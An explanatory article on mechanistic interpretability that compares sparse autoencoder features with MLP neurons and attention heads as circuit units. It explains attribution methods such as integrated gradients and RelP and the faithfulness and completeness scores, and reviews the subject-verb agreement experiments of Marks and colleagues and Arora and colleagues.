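# Are sparse autoencoder features better circuit units than neurons or attention heads?

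## What can a circuit be made of, and how are the choices compared?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. One of its main objects of study is the circuit, a subset of a model's internal units, with the connections between them, that accounts for one usually narrow behaviour. For example, a language model may continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". The circuit for this behaviour would be the internal parts, from a handful to thousands, that carry the information that the noun is plural through to the verb.

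That definition doesn't specify what the parts are. Researchers have built circuits for language models from attention heads, whole layers and individual neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed using "features" instead, which a second network called a sparse autoencoder extracts from the first one's activations, because they considered heads and neurons too hard to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) disputed the need for the second network. To follow the dispute, readers need terms for the parts of the model, the ways researchers pick a circuit out of it, and the scores they give the result.

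### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of some hundreds or thousands of numbers and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the vector. Each one adds something to it, and the running total is the residual stream. At layer i, for one token position,

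r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where a is the output of the layer's attention part and m the output of its MLP part (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an ordinary small feed-forward network). After the last layer a linear map converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it through one linear projection and adds its output back through another.

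The attention part consists of several attention heads running in parallel, each of which moves information between token positions. For a given position, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens up to that point, takes a weighted mixture of what the residual stream holds there, and adds a projection of the mixture to the stream at the original position. In "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to carry the information that "athlete" is singular past "managers" to the end of the phrase, where it predicts the verb, and only attention can move that information. Because the heads' outputs add up, a researcher can switch off one head and leave the others running, which makes heads a natural first choice of unit.

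The MLP part works on each position separately. It projects the stream up into a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function to each number there, and projects the result back down:

h = φ(W_in r),  m = W_out h

The function φ might be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Newer models use a gated version, in which the hidden layer is the product of two projections. Elhage and colleagues note that the hidden layer typically has four times as many entries as the stream has dimensions.

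### Two things called a neuron

The word "neuron" can mean an entry of h or an entry of m. An entry of h, taken after the nonlinearity and before the projection back down, is an MLP activation. An entry of m, one of the numbers the MLP adds to the stream, is an MLP output coordinate. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, including MLP output coordinates, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. Arora and colleagues base their argument on MLP activations.

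The two differ in whether their axes mean anything. If the whole residual stream is rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match, the model's behaviour stays exactly the same. So the architecture gives no reason to expect the seventh coordinate of an MLP's output to be more meaningful than a random direction in the same space.

The same trick fails in the hidden layer because φ acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the hidden layer's axes are built into the computation in a way that the stream's axes are not. Such a set of axes is usually called a privileged basis. It makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with single coordinates, but does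 not guarantee it.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a report on Anthropic's website, notes that individual stream coordinates matter more than the rotation argument allows. It rules out layer normalization and floating-point rounding as causes and tentatively attributes the effect to the Adam optimizer, which rescales each dimension separately during training. Output coordinates are therefore a poorly motivated unit, though perhaps not a meaningless one. The result of a comparison changes a great deal depending on which of the two kinds of neuron a researcher uses as the baseline.

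### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers looked beyond neurons largely because many neurons don't have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Finding this neuron in a circuit explains little, because we can't tell from its presence alone which of the four roles it plays there.

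The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. For example, a single number h can represent two non-negative quantities if the first pushes h up and the second pushes it down. A decoder that reads the positive part of h as the first quantity and the negative part as the second makes a mistake only when both are present, which hardly ever happens if each is rare. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that as the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

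There is reason to expect this kind of crowding in a transformer. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the MLPs in earlier layers together have about a hundred times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and the MLPs in later layers have about the same number. Everything passed from the earlier MLPs to the later ones goes through the stream.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about trained models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues observe that a network can keep all its features at right angles and still have polysemantic neurons if those directions are not aligned with the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues found another way that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. A model might have one neuron, which either fires or stays silent, and four equally common, mutually exclusive situations to handle,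 A to D, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so ordinary training will favor the neuron that fires for both.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a small network that takes one activation vector x from the model, say the output of the MLP at layer 3, and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

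x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction of length one, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that direction on the input x, and b is a constant. A feature is one entry in this dictionary, consisting of a direction and its strength. An encoder computes the strengths with a linear map followed by a ReLU, so they are never negative and are often exactly zero. The last term, ε(x), is the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

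Marks and colleagues trained such dictionaries on Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers and a stream 512 numbers wide. They made each dictionary 64 times wider than the vector it decomposes, which comes to 32,768 features. With that many directions in a 512-dimensional space there are endlessly many ways of writing the same x, and the training objective has to choose among them:

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖₂ + λ‖f‖₁

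Here x̂ is the rebuilt vector, x minus its error. The first term penalizes bad reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of the feature strengths, and the constant λ (0.1 in their case) sets its weight relative to the first. The directions are kept at length one because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match.

Researchers want a small L0, which is the number of features with non-zero strength on an input, averaged over many inputs. Because L0 changes in jumps, it gives training no gradient to follow, so training penalizes the sum of the feature strengths instead. In the dictionaries of Marks and colleagues, L0 ranges from 3 at the token embeddings to 215 at one of the attention layers. The densest dictionary therefore uses an average of about 215 of its 32,768 features to describe a vector of 512 numbers, which is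 a small share of the dictionary but not especially sparse relative to the vector.

The error ε is not negligible either. Marks and colleagues put it at 1 to 15 percent of the variance of x, but their layer-by-layer figures include one attention layer where the dictionary leaves 17 percent unexplained. Dictionaries differ in quality, which affects any circuit built from them.

A circuit of features has to handle the part of each activation that its dictionaries miss. Marks and colleagues treat this error, ε, at each location as a separate unit, called an error node, which a circuit can include or leave out like a feature. Features plus error always add up to the original activation. But an error node is a vector with as many dimensions as the layer output it belongs to, and nobody can say what it means, yet it counts as one unit. Neurons need no error node, because a full set of neurons is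 the layer.

Some studies use transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features stand in for the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE's features reconstruct an activation at one point.

### Finding the units that matter

To look for a circuit, researchers need inputs that elicit the behaviour and a number that measures it. For subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues use pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. With "The teacher" as the clean input and "The teachers" as the patch input, the measure m is the log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is".

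The direct way to test a unit is patching. Run the model on the clean input, but force that one unit to the value it takes on the patch input, and see how far m moves. The result is the unit's indirect effect:

IE(a) = m(clean input, with a set to a_patch) − m(clean input)

A unit that encodes whether the subject is singular or plural will shift m towards "are", while a unit unrelated to agreement will leave m unchanged. Testing every feature this way takes a lot of compute because each would need its own run of the model, and Pythia-70M has more than 600,000 features at every token position, counting the token embeddings and the three dictionaries at each of six layers.

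Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. It takes the slope of m with respect to the unit at its clean value and assumes that the slope holds all the way to the patch value:

IE(a) ≈ ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean), with the gradient taken at a_clean

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, and two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute it for every unit at once. The method extends easily to features. During the forward pass, Marks and colleagues replace each activation with its decomposition into features and error, which leaves the activation's value unchanged but lets the gradient calculation reach each feature fᵢ.

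Attribution patching uses a linear estimate, which can be wrong when m is not linear in a unit's activation. For example, suppose m rises one for one with the activation up to 1 and is flat beyond that. If the clean activation is 3 and the patch activation is 0, patching the unit lowers m by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

Integrated gradients deals with this by sampling the slope at several points on the way from one value to the other and averaging:

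IE(a) ≈ (a_patch − a_clean) · (1/N) Σ ∇ₐm, with the gradients taken at N points between a_patch and a_clean

In the invented case, the slope is 1 along a third of the path and 0 along the rest, so the exact average is ⅓, and ⅓ times −3 gives the right answer, −1. With ten evenly spaced points (0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7), four fall on the sloping stretch and the estimate is −1.2, which is off by a fifth but much closer than zero. Both Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues use ten points. Marks and colleagues report that plain attribution patching is accurate for most features and error nodes but underestimates effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, and that integrated gradients improves those estimates considerably. Integrated gradients takes more computation, because units that feed into one another need separate passes.

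Arora and colleagues add that there are several ways to apply integrated gradients inside a model, depending on whether one gradually changes the unit between its two values or changes the model's input, and that these need not produce the same scores. A comparison between kinds of unit is always partly a test of how well the attribution method ranks each kind.

Once every unit has a score, the researcher builds the circuit from those whose estimated effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold in size, or from the k highest-scoring units. Lowering the threshold in steps produces a series of larger circuits. A similar calculation scores the connections between units. When the inputs follow a template, with the subject always in the same position, both teams count the same unit at two token positions as two nodes, which raises the node count for every kind of unit.

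### Scoring a circuit

A list of important units might still be a poor account of the behaviour. The standard check is to run the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. Mean ablation sets each unit outside the circuit to its average value over the dataset, which removes information specific to the sentence and keeps what the sentences have in common. Setting units to zero is simpler, but it can push the model into states it never reaches on real text.

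Write m(M) for the average measure on the full model, m(∅) for the measure with every unit ablated, m(C) for the circuit alone, and m(M∖C) for the model with the circuit removed. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Faithfulness is the share of task performance that the circuit keeps, and its ideal value is 1. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is removed, and its ideal value is 0.

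In an example with invented numbers, the full model scores 4.0 and the fully ablated one 0.5, so there are 3.5 points of performance to explain. The circuit alone scores 3.3, which gives a faithfulness of (3.3 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.80. With the circuit removed, the model scores 0.9, which gives a completeness of (0.9 − 0.5) / 3.5, or about 0.11. The two figures need not add up to 1, because units interact. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because some units push the model towards the wrong verb and a circuit that omits them can do better than the full model.

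If the model in the invented example instead scored 3.0 after losing the circuit, faithfulness would still be 0.80, but completeness would be 0.71, and most of the behaviour would survive without the units that supposedly account for it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, trace this kind of failure to OR gates, in which two parallel paths each suffice for the same job. A faithful circuit needs only one of the paths, so a search that rewards small circuits will drop the other. Gradient estimates can miss both. Patching either path alone changes nothing, because the other still does the job, so both may score near zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that linear estimates made in this way miss OR gates entirely. Backup paths could well be more common among some kinds of unit than others, which is one reason to look at both faithfulness and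 completeness.

### What "better" can mean

One kind of unit can make better circuits than another in three senses. Its circuits can need fewer units to reach the same faithfulness. They can be more faithful, either at a given size or in the maximum they reach. Or the units can be easier for people to understand. Studies have tested all three, and success on one only weakly predicts success on the others.

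Within any one kind of unit, circuit size trades off against faithfulness; Chen and colleagues note that sparser circuits tend to be less faithful. A fair comparison therefore uses the whole curve of faithfulness against size for both features and neurons, not a single point from each. Even then, the same size means different things for different units. One layer of Pythia-70M has 8 attention heads, 2,048 MLP activations, 512 MLP output coordinates and, in the dictionaries described above, 32,768 features for each place where there is an SAE. Ten heads can therefore be a large share of the model, while ten features are a tiny one. A low feature count also means little if the circuit relies mostly on a few error nodes, since each of those carries a full vector.

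Without error nodes, the problem affects faithfulness instead. The features alone cannot fully reconstruct the activations, so even a circuit containing every feature in every dictionary may fall short of the full model. A circuit containing every neuron is the full model, so its faithfulness is 1 by definition. Features may well do clearly better than neurons in small circuits but worse in large ones.

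Readability is a separate criterion. Researchers usually measure it by showing people (or another language model) the text on which a unit is most active and asking for a description or a rating. This tests what activates the unit, but may not test what the unit does in the network. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature that is easy to describe need not be one that the network uses. A unit can also matter a great deal and be very hard to describe, as a polysemantic attention head is. Circuit size affects readability too. Arora and colleagues, who argue for neurons, concede that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, no matter how exactly it reproduces the model.

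## Why were feature circuits first judged smaller than neuron circuits?

The case that feature circuits are smaller rests largely on one experiment on subject-verb agreement. In 2024, Marks and colleagues used the same method to search Pythia-70M for agreement circuits twice, once among the features of their sparse autoencoders and once among what they called neurons. Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. How much of that gap is due to the features depends on what Marks and colleagues counted as a neuron and on what else they included in the feature circuits.

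### The agreement experiment

The task came in four versions. In each, the model has to choose between the singular and the plural form of a verb.

| Structure | Example input | Verb forms compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
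| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

In the first two structures, the subject comes right before the verb. In the other two, a phrase with its own noun separates the subject from the verb, and the verb must agree with "athlete" or "secretaries" rather than the nearer noun.

Marks and colleagues scored every unit with integrated gradients. The feature circuits were built from features and error nodes at the token embeddings and at the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of all six layers. For the neuron circuits, they ran the same search over the individual coordinates of the model's activation vectors.

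The mean ablation used each unit's average at its own token position, because the sentences share a template. Averaging over the second tokens of "The parents", "The teacher" and so on keeps the information that the token is a noun, but not whether it is singular or plural. Averaging over every token would mix in articles and verbs, so the ablated model would lose more than the information under study.

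Marks and colleagues then tested the circuits on sentences they had not used in the search. This caused a problem in the early layers, which mostly process particular words. The diagram of one circuit they presented in 2025 includes embedding features for "boy", "woman" and "mother", which would not help with a test sentence about a pilot. So they ignored the first third of each circuit and measured faithfulness only from layer 2 on, counting from 0. They did the same for neurons, so the rule doesn't obviously favour either kind of unit. But the scores don't measure whether the search found the right units in the embeddings and the first two layers, where many of the nodes are.

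### How large the gap was

The published version of the study adds a second model, Gemma-2-2B, with ready-made dictionaries only 8 times as wide as the vectors they decompose, versus 64 times in Pythia-70M. In Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues needed about 500 feature nodes for most of the performance and about 50,000 neurons for half. The gap in nodes is about 15-fold in Pythia-70M and 100-fold in Gemma-2-2B. Both ratios understate the gap a little, since the features had to account for more of the behaviour than the neurons did.

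Feature circuits also looked smaller in the completeness tests. Ablating only a few of their nodes eliminated the model's ability to pick the right verb, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B. If the models had a second, independent route for the same information, they should have kept some of their performance after losing a few features. The result therefore suggests that subject-verb agreement depends on a small number of bottlenecks, at least in these short template sentences.

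### What counted as a neuron

The neurons in this comparison were coordinates of the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, not MLP activations. An invented example shows why that handicaps the baseline.

Suppose the model represents "plural" as one direction in its 512-dimensional residual stream, with equal weight on all 512 coordinates. A circuit that keeps k of those coordinates and sets the rest to their averages keeps k/512 of the plural signal. To keep half of the signal at one token position and one place in the model, the circuit needs 256 coordinates. If a feature lines up with the direction, a circuit can keep the whole signal there with a single node.

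We should therefore expect this kind of gap whenever the directions that matter don't line up with the coordinate axes, and nothing in the architecture makes them line up in the residual stream. The experiment is good evidence that features are better units than arbitrary axes, but much weaker evidence that they are better than neurons in the strict sense, because the search left out Pythia-70M's 12,288 MLP activations. Arora and colleagues later reran the comparison with those activations included.

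### What the error nodes contributed

The search could also select error nodes for feature circuits, an advantage that neuron circuits didn't have. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that these nodes are too coarse to be compared fairly with neurons, and they plotted two more curves for feature circuits, one with no error nodes and one with only the residual-stream error nodes.

Without the MLP and attention error nodes, the circuits did somewhat worse. Without the residual-stream error nodes, performance collapsed, and even large circuits no longer came close to the full model's performance. *RelP* (2025), a paper on a refined form of attribution patching, reports the same pattern for the same model and dictionaries.

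The reason is probably where the dictionaries are placed. An attention or MLP output is one of many contributions to the residual stream, so losing part of it leaves the others intact. The residual stream holds everything that later layers receive, so anything its dictionary misses is lost to them, and the next layer's dictionary loses a bit more.

The training statistics fit this explanation. Marks and colleagues measured how much the model's prediction loss rises when a dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activation at a single place. The loss rose by 0.01 to 0.05 for attention outputs, 0.06 to 0.15 for MLP outputs, and 0.24 to 0.58 for the residual stream. These are averages over ordinary text, not agreement sentences, but they show that the model depends more on what the residual-stream dictionaries leave out.

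The circuits with fewer than 100 nodes could also use vectors that the dictionaries left unexplained, so their size doesn't show that 100 interpretable features are enough to do the task.

The completeness result holds up better against this objection. Marks and colleagues found that ablating a few features destroyed performance even when they left every error node in place, so the error nodes evidently didn't carry enough information about the subject's number to make up for the loss. The features were therefore necessary for the behaviour, but not sufficient on their own for all of it.

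### The circuit that people actually read

A circuit with 100 nodes is small compared with one of 1,500 neurons, but it is still a lot to interpret by hand. For their worked example, agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to annotate. It had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it accounted for about a fifth of the performance that faithfulness measures. The corresponding circuit for Gemma-2-2B had 223 nodes and the same faithfulness.

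The annotations make sense together. In a sentence like "The girls that the assistants hate", 48 features and 8 error nodes at the subject detect whether it is singular or plural. At "that", 5 features and 4 error nodes detect the start of a clause that will separate the subject from its verb. At the last word, 16 features and 5 error nodes promote singular or plural verb forms, using information about the subject carried forward by attention. The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares more than 85 percent of its features with this one, which suggests that the model handles both structures in much the same way.

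But 17 of the 86 nodes are error nodes. Each contains 512 numbers, for a total of 8,704, nearly six times the 1,500 coordinates in the neuron circuit. Most of these numbers are small, though, because an error is only what remains after reconstruction.

The faithfulness of only 0.21 for 86 nodes is also odd, because fewer than 100 nodes supposedly account for most of the behaviour. That claim may come from an average over the four structures, of which sentences with a relative clause are the longest, and this may explain part of the gap. The 86 nodes also include embedding and early-layer features, which the faithfulness test skips. In any case, the circuit that people could read was different from the one that was faithful.

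### Counting nodes and counting bits

Even without the error nodes, 100 and 1,500 are not directly comparable, because a feature circuit is selected from far more candidates. The six layers have 18 dictionaries of 32,768 features each, or about 590,000 in total, while the same 18 places have 9,216 coordinates.

One way to allow for this is to ask how much information it takes to say which units are in the circuit. Naming one item out of N takes log₂ N bits, so picking one of eight takes three bits. Naming a set of k items, where the order doesn't matter, takes log₂ C(N, k) bits, where C(N, k) is the number of ways of choosing k items from N. The following is a rough calculation of that kind. It does not come from Marks and colleagues, and it ignores token positions:

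- 100 features out of 589,824: about 1,400 bits, or 14 bits per feature.
- 1,500 coordinates out of 9,216: about 5,900 bits, or 4 bits per coordinate.

Measured by the bits needed to name each circuit's nodes, the 15-fold gap in node count shrinks to about 4-fold. If the same unit at five token positions counts as five possible nodes, the feature circuit takes about 1,600 bits and the neuron circuit about 9,500, a gap of nearly 6-fold. Excluding features that rarely fire would change the total little. Between 12 and 45 percent of each dictionary's entries fired at least once in a batch of 512 tokens, and if only a quarter of the entries were ever in use, naming 100 of them would take just 200 fewer bits. For Gemma-2-2B, where the gap in node count is 100-fold, a correction of similar size would still leave a gap of more than 20-fold.

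The strongest reason to measure circuit size in bits rather than nodes is that a larger dictionary can lower the node count without making the explanation simpler. In the extreme case, a dictionary would have a separate entry for every activation vector the model ever produces. Any circuit would then need only one node per location in the model and token position, but it would explain nothing, because all of the complexity would have moved into the dictionary. The node count would be low, while a count in bits would include the extra information needed to specify each entry in a larger dictionary.

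Measuring circuit size in bits still favours features, because the calculation leaves out the size of the dictionary. The directions of 590,000 features take up about 300 million numbers, roughly four times as many as a 70-million-parameter model contains. Neurons lie along the coordinate axes, so their directions don't need to be stored. But researchers train a dictionary once and can then use it for every behaviour, so it would be unfair to count its full size against a single circuit.

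The plain node count is still the better measure for someone who has to read the circuit. A person reads each node separately, and the time this takes doesn't depend on how many other features the dictionary contains. If a feature is no harder to read than a neuron (crowdworkers in the same study found features easier), then reading 100 nodes takes one-fifteenth of the work of reading 1,500. The bit count matters for the claim that features give a shorter description of the mechanism. Features do have that advantage, but it is much smaller than it first looked.

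### Feature circuits after 2024

Most later work on feature circuits compares ways of finding them and takes the choice of features over neurons for granted. It therefore gives evidence about how small feature circuits can get, but rarely about whether neurons would have done worse.

The smallest reported circuits come from *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, which studies a much larger model. One of them reaches 95 percent faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. The researchers optimized a mask that switches each feature on or off, and found this much more effective than keeping the features with the highest attribution scores. They also placed SAEs only at intervals in the residual stream, so the model's ordinary computation between them adds no nodes to the count. The size of a feature circuit therefore depends on the search method and the number of places with an SAE,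 as well as on the features. The paper's main comparison is with other ways of selecting features, not with neuron circuits.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces interventions with sparse regression. Its method, CircuitLasso, records the model's features on many sentences and predicts each layer's features from those of the layer before. A penalty drives most of the regression coefficients to zero, and the remaining ones are the circuit's connections. The method takes little compute because it needs no backward passes through the model.

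Yin and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small on the task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. The circuits were about as faithful and complete as those from the method of Marks and colleagues when both excluded SAE errors. However, Yin and colleagues computed these scores on the training sentences, where good results are easier to get. Their predictor of grammaticality, fitted to the last layer's features, was right on 95.7 percent of the training sentences but only 72.8 percent of the test sentences. With a penalty strong enough to make almost all its coefficients zero, it was still right on 69.1 percent of the test sentences. The features had evidently picked up little about grammaticality that carried over to new sentences, so finding a faithful circuit for this predictor is not much of an achievement.

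Yin and colleagues also ran CircuitLasso on neurons, but in a separate benchmark of transformers with known circuits. That benchmark compared CircuitLasso with other search methods, not neurons with features. They explicitly present as a conjecture the idea that SAE features represent the model's processing more faithfully.

A replication in GPT-2 small had negative results. In a LessWrong post, David describes a project that applied the algorithm of Marks and colleagues to single prompts, to see whether the connections between features would explain why the model predicts a given next word. For each of five prompts, the project identified the feature with the largest estimated effect on the prediction. That feature promoted the model's top-ranked word in only two cases: a closing parenthesis after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the".

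Even in these two cases, tracing the connections backwards didn't help. Of the three upstream features that most influenced the parenthesis feature, two had no clear meaning and the third responded to casual exclamations. The top three for the "question" feature were the same exclamation feature, one of the same unclear features, and another unclear one. Features that rank highest for two unrelated predictions explain little about either. David concludes that dictionaries trained separately for each place in the model can't be combined into full explanations, and that circuits need features that span several layers.

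David's project used only five prompts and reported neither a faithfulness score nor a neuron baseline, so it is evidence about how readable the connections are, not about circuit size. Its set-up was also harder than the agreement task. Marks and colleagues compared pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, so features equally active in both drop out of the score. David's project scored features by their effect on the prediction loss for one prompt, with no second sentence to compare against. Features that are active on almost any text could therefore rank highly, which may be why the same ones appeared twice.

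Among these later studies, *RelP* does compare features with neurons on the agreement task. Its refined attribution method produced more faithful neuron circuits than integrated gradients did, and it also improved the feature circuits that had no attention or MLP error nodes. A better ranking of neurons would therefore probably have needed fewer than the 1,500 in the original count.

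## Does the advantage survive a stronger neuron baseline?

On subject-verb agreement, the advantage largely disappears. Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison, but they searched among MLP activations as well as the output coordinates that Marks and colleagues had used, and they ranked the units with RelP instead of integrated gradients. With both changes, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of SAE features. However, the new result covers less of the model than the old one, and there are signs that agreement is one of the easier behaviours for neurons.

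### The rerun on larger models

Arora and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, which has over a hundred times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They took the features from Llama Scope, a published collection of SAEs, using the dictionaries that are 8 times as wide as the vectors they decompose. They kept the same four sentence structures, and for each one they chose the circuit on 300 pairs of sentences and scored it on 40 other pairs. They measured the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, which equals the difference in log-probability.

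Marks and colleagues let a single circuit include features from all over the model, whereas Arora and colleagues drew a separate curve for each kind of unit at each location. They drew one curve for MLP activations, and one each for the coordinates and the SAE features of the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream. This allows a closer comparison, because MLP activations can be compared with SAE features of the same MLPs' outputs.

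### From MLP outputs to MLP activations

With integrated gradients doing the ranking in both cases, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. The reason becomes clearer if we write the MLP's output as a sum over its hidden layer:

m = Σⱼ hⱼ wⱼ

Here hⱼ is the activation of neuron j and wⱼ is its column of W_out. The sum has the same form as an SAE decomposition, but it is exact. One neuron can therefore write along the whole direction that represents "plural", which an output coordinate cannot do.

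Arora and colleagues found that attribution scores were more spread out and more extreme for MLP activations than for the other kinds of neuron, so a few top-ranked units accounted for more of the total. High-scoring activations also appeared throughout the model, while high-scoring output coordinates clustered in the last two layers.

Changing what counts as a neuron also made circuits about 100 times smaller in Gemma-2-2B, the model in which Marks and colleagues had found feature circuits about 100 times smaller than neuron circuits. The two factors aren't quite comparable, since the earlier experiment covered the whole model and this one covers the MLPs, but the new definition reduced circuit size about as much as switching from neurons to features had.

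The neurons in these circuits are also partly interpretable. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject and the preposition, they found mostly middle-layer neurons that encode whether the noun is singular or plural, including one in layer 17 that responds to plural nouns in several languages. At the last word, they found late-layer neurons that encode whether the next word, the verb, will be singular or plural. This arrangement resembles the one Marks and colleagues had annotated in their feature circuit.

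With integrated gradients, however, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. Only a better ranking closed the remaining gap.

### How RelP ranks the units

RelP is short for relevance patching. Arora and colleagues developed their version at the same time as the 2025 paper of that name. Like attribution patching, it multiplies a unit's change in activation by a slope. The difference lies in how it calculates the slope. The forward pass runs as usual, but during the backward pass RelP holds part of each non-linear operation constant:

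| Operation | What it computes | What RelP holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x divided by its own root-mean-square size | the size |
| SiLU, the nonlinearity in Llama's MLPs | x · σ(x), where σ(x) runs from 0 to 1 | σ(x) |
| Attention | a weighted sum of vectors from earlier tokens | the weights |

The SiLU rule treats σ(x) as a constant when computing the slope. At x = 0.5, σ(x) is about 0.62, so the output is about 0.31. The true slope at that point is about 0.74, and multiplying it by 0.5 gives 0.37, which overstates the output by 19 percent. With σ(x) held constant, the slope is about 0.62, and multiplying it by 0.5 gives the output exactly.

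Normalisation causes a more serious problem. It divides the input vector by its size, so doubling the input leaves the output unchanged. Multiplying each coordinate by its true slope and adding up the results therefore gives about zero, even though the output depends entirely on the input. If we treat the size as a constant, normalisation becomes an ordinary rescaling, and the products add up to the output again.

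Gated MLPs need one more rule. Their hidden layer multiplies two projections of the input, and without a correction each would get full credit for the product. If the gate is 2 and the other factor is 3, the product is 6. The gate's credit is its slope times its value, 3 × 2 = 6, and the other factor's credit is 2 × 3 = 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient at each such multiplication, so each factor gets 3 and the credits add up to the product. Without this half rule, the credit would double at every gated MLP along a path, and a path through ten of them would be counted 1,024 times.

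The score of a unit a is then

RelP(a) = (a_clean − a_patch) · ∇ₐm, with the gradient taken under these rules

One backward pass scores every unit, whereas integrated gradients took ten passes in this experiment. Arora and colleagues prove that under the rules the total credit stays the same as it passes back from layer to layer. Their proof is for scores that multiply the slope by the activation itself, so it doesn't strictly cover the formula above, which uses the difference between two activations.

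Holding the attention weights constant leaves out any effect a unit has by changing where an attention head attends. This probably matters little in the agreement task, because the two sentences of a pair have the same structure and the heads are unlikely to attend to different positions. It could matter more in a task where the model must first find the right word.

Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of circuit-finding methods whose units are whole attention heads and MLPs. The score is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better. RelP and the plain single-slope estimate both averaged 0.08 over five tasks, while integrated gradients averaged 0.10 or 0.16, depending on the variant. RelP therefore showed no average benefit over the simplest method for large components,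 and the evidence that it ranks individual neurons better comes from the agreement task.

### About 200 neurons

RelP clearly improved the circuits of MLP activations, and about 200 activations were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. It only slightly improved the circuits of SAE features on MLP outputs and did not improve the circuits of residual-stream SAE features. Arora and colleagues conclude that MLP activations and SAE features are equally sparse.

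They then varied the set-up to see whether the result depended on it:

| Variation | Result for MLP activations |
|---|---|
| Llama, search without paired sentences, mean ablation | Considerably smaller circuits than with any other unit; RelP does better than integrated gradients |
| Llama, search without paired sentences, zero ablation | Again the smallest circuits, and again RelP does better |
| Gemma-2-2B, dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features | About 100 times smaller than with output coordinates; close to the features at both widths |
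| Gemma-2-9B, dictionaries of about 16,000 features | Much smaller than with output coordinates; competitive with the features |

In the unpaired searches, the method is given "The parents" without "The parent" and scores each unit by comparing its activation with zero. This makes the method more practical, because real-world text rarely comes in pairs that differ in one respect. It is only a partial step toward practical use, however, since the sentences still follow the four templates and the test still compares the singular verb with the plural one.

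The Gemma results are weaker than the Llama result. Arora and colleagues report that neurons in Gemma-2-2B substantially narrow the gap with the features, which is less than a tie. But a wider dictionary didn't make the feature circuits noticeably smaller, so dictionary width alone probably doesn't explain why the features didn't pull ahead.

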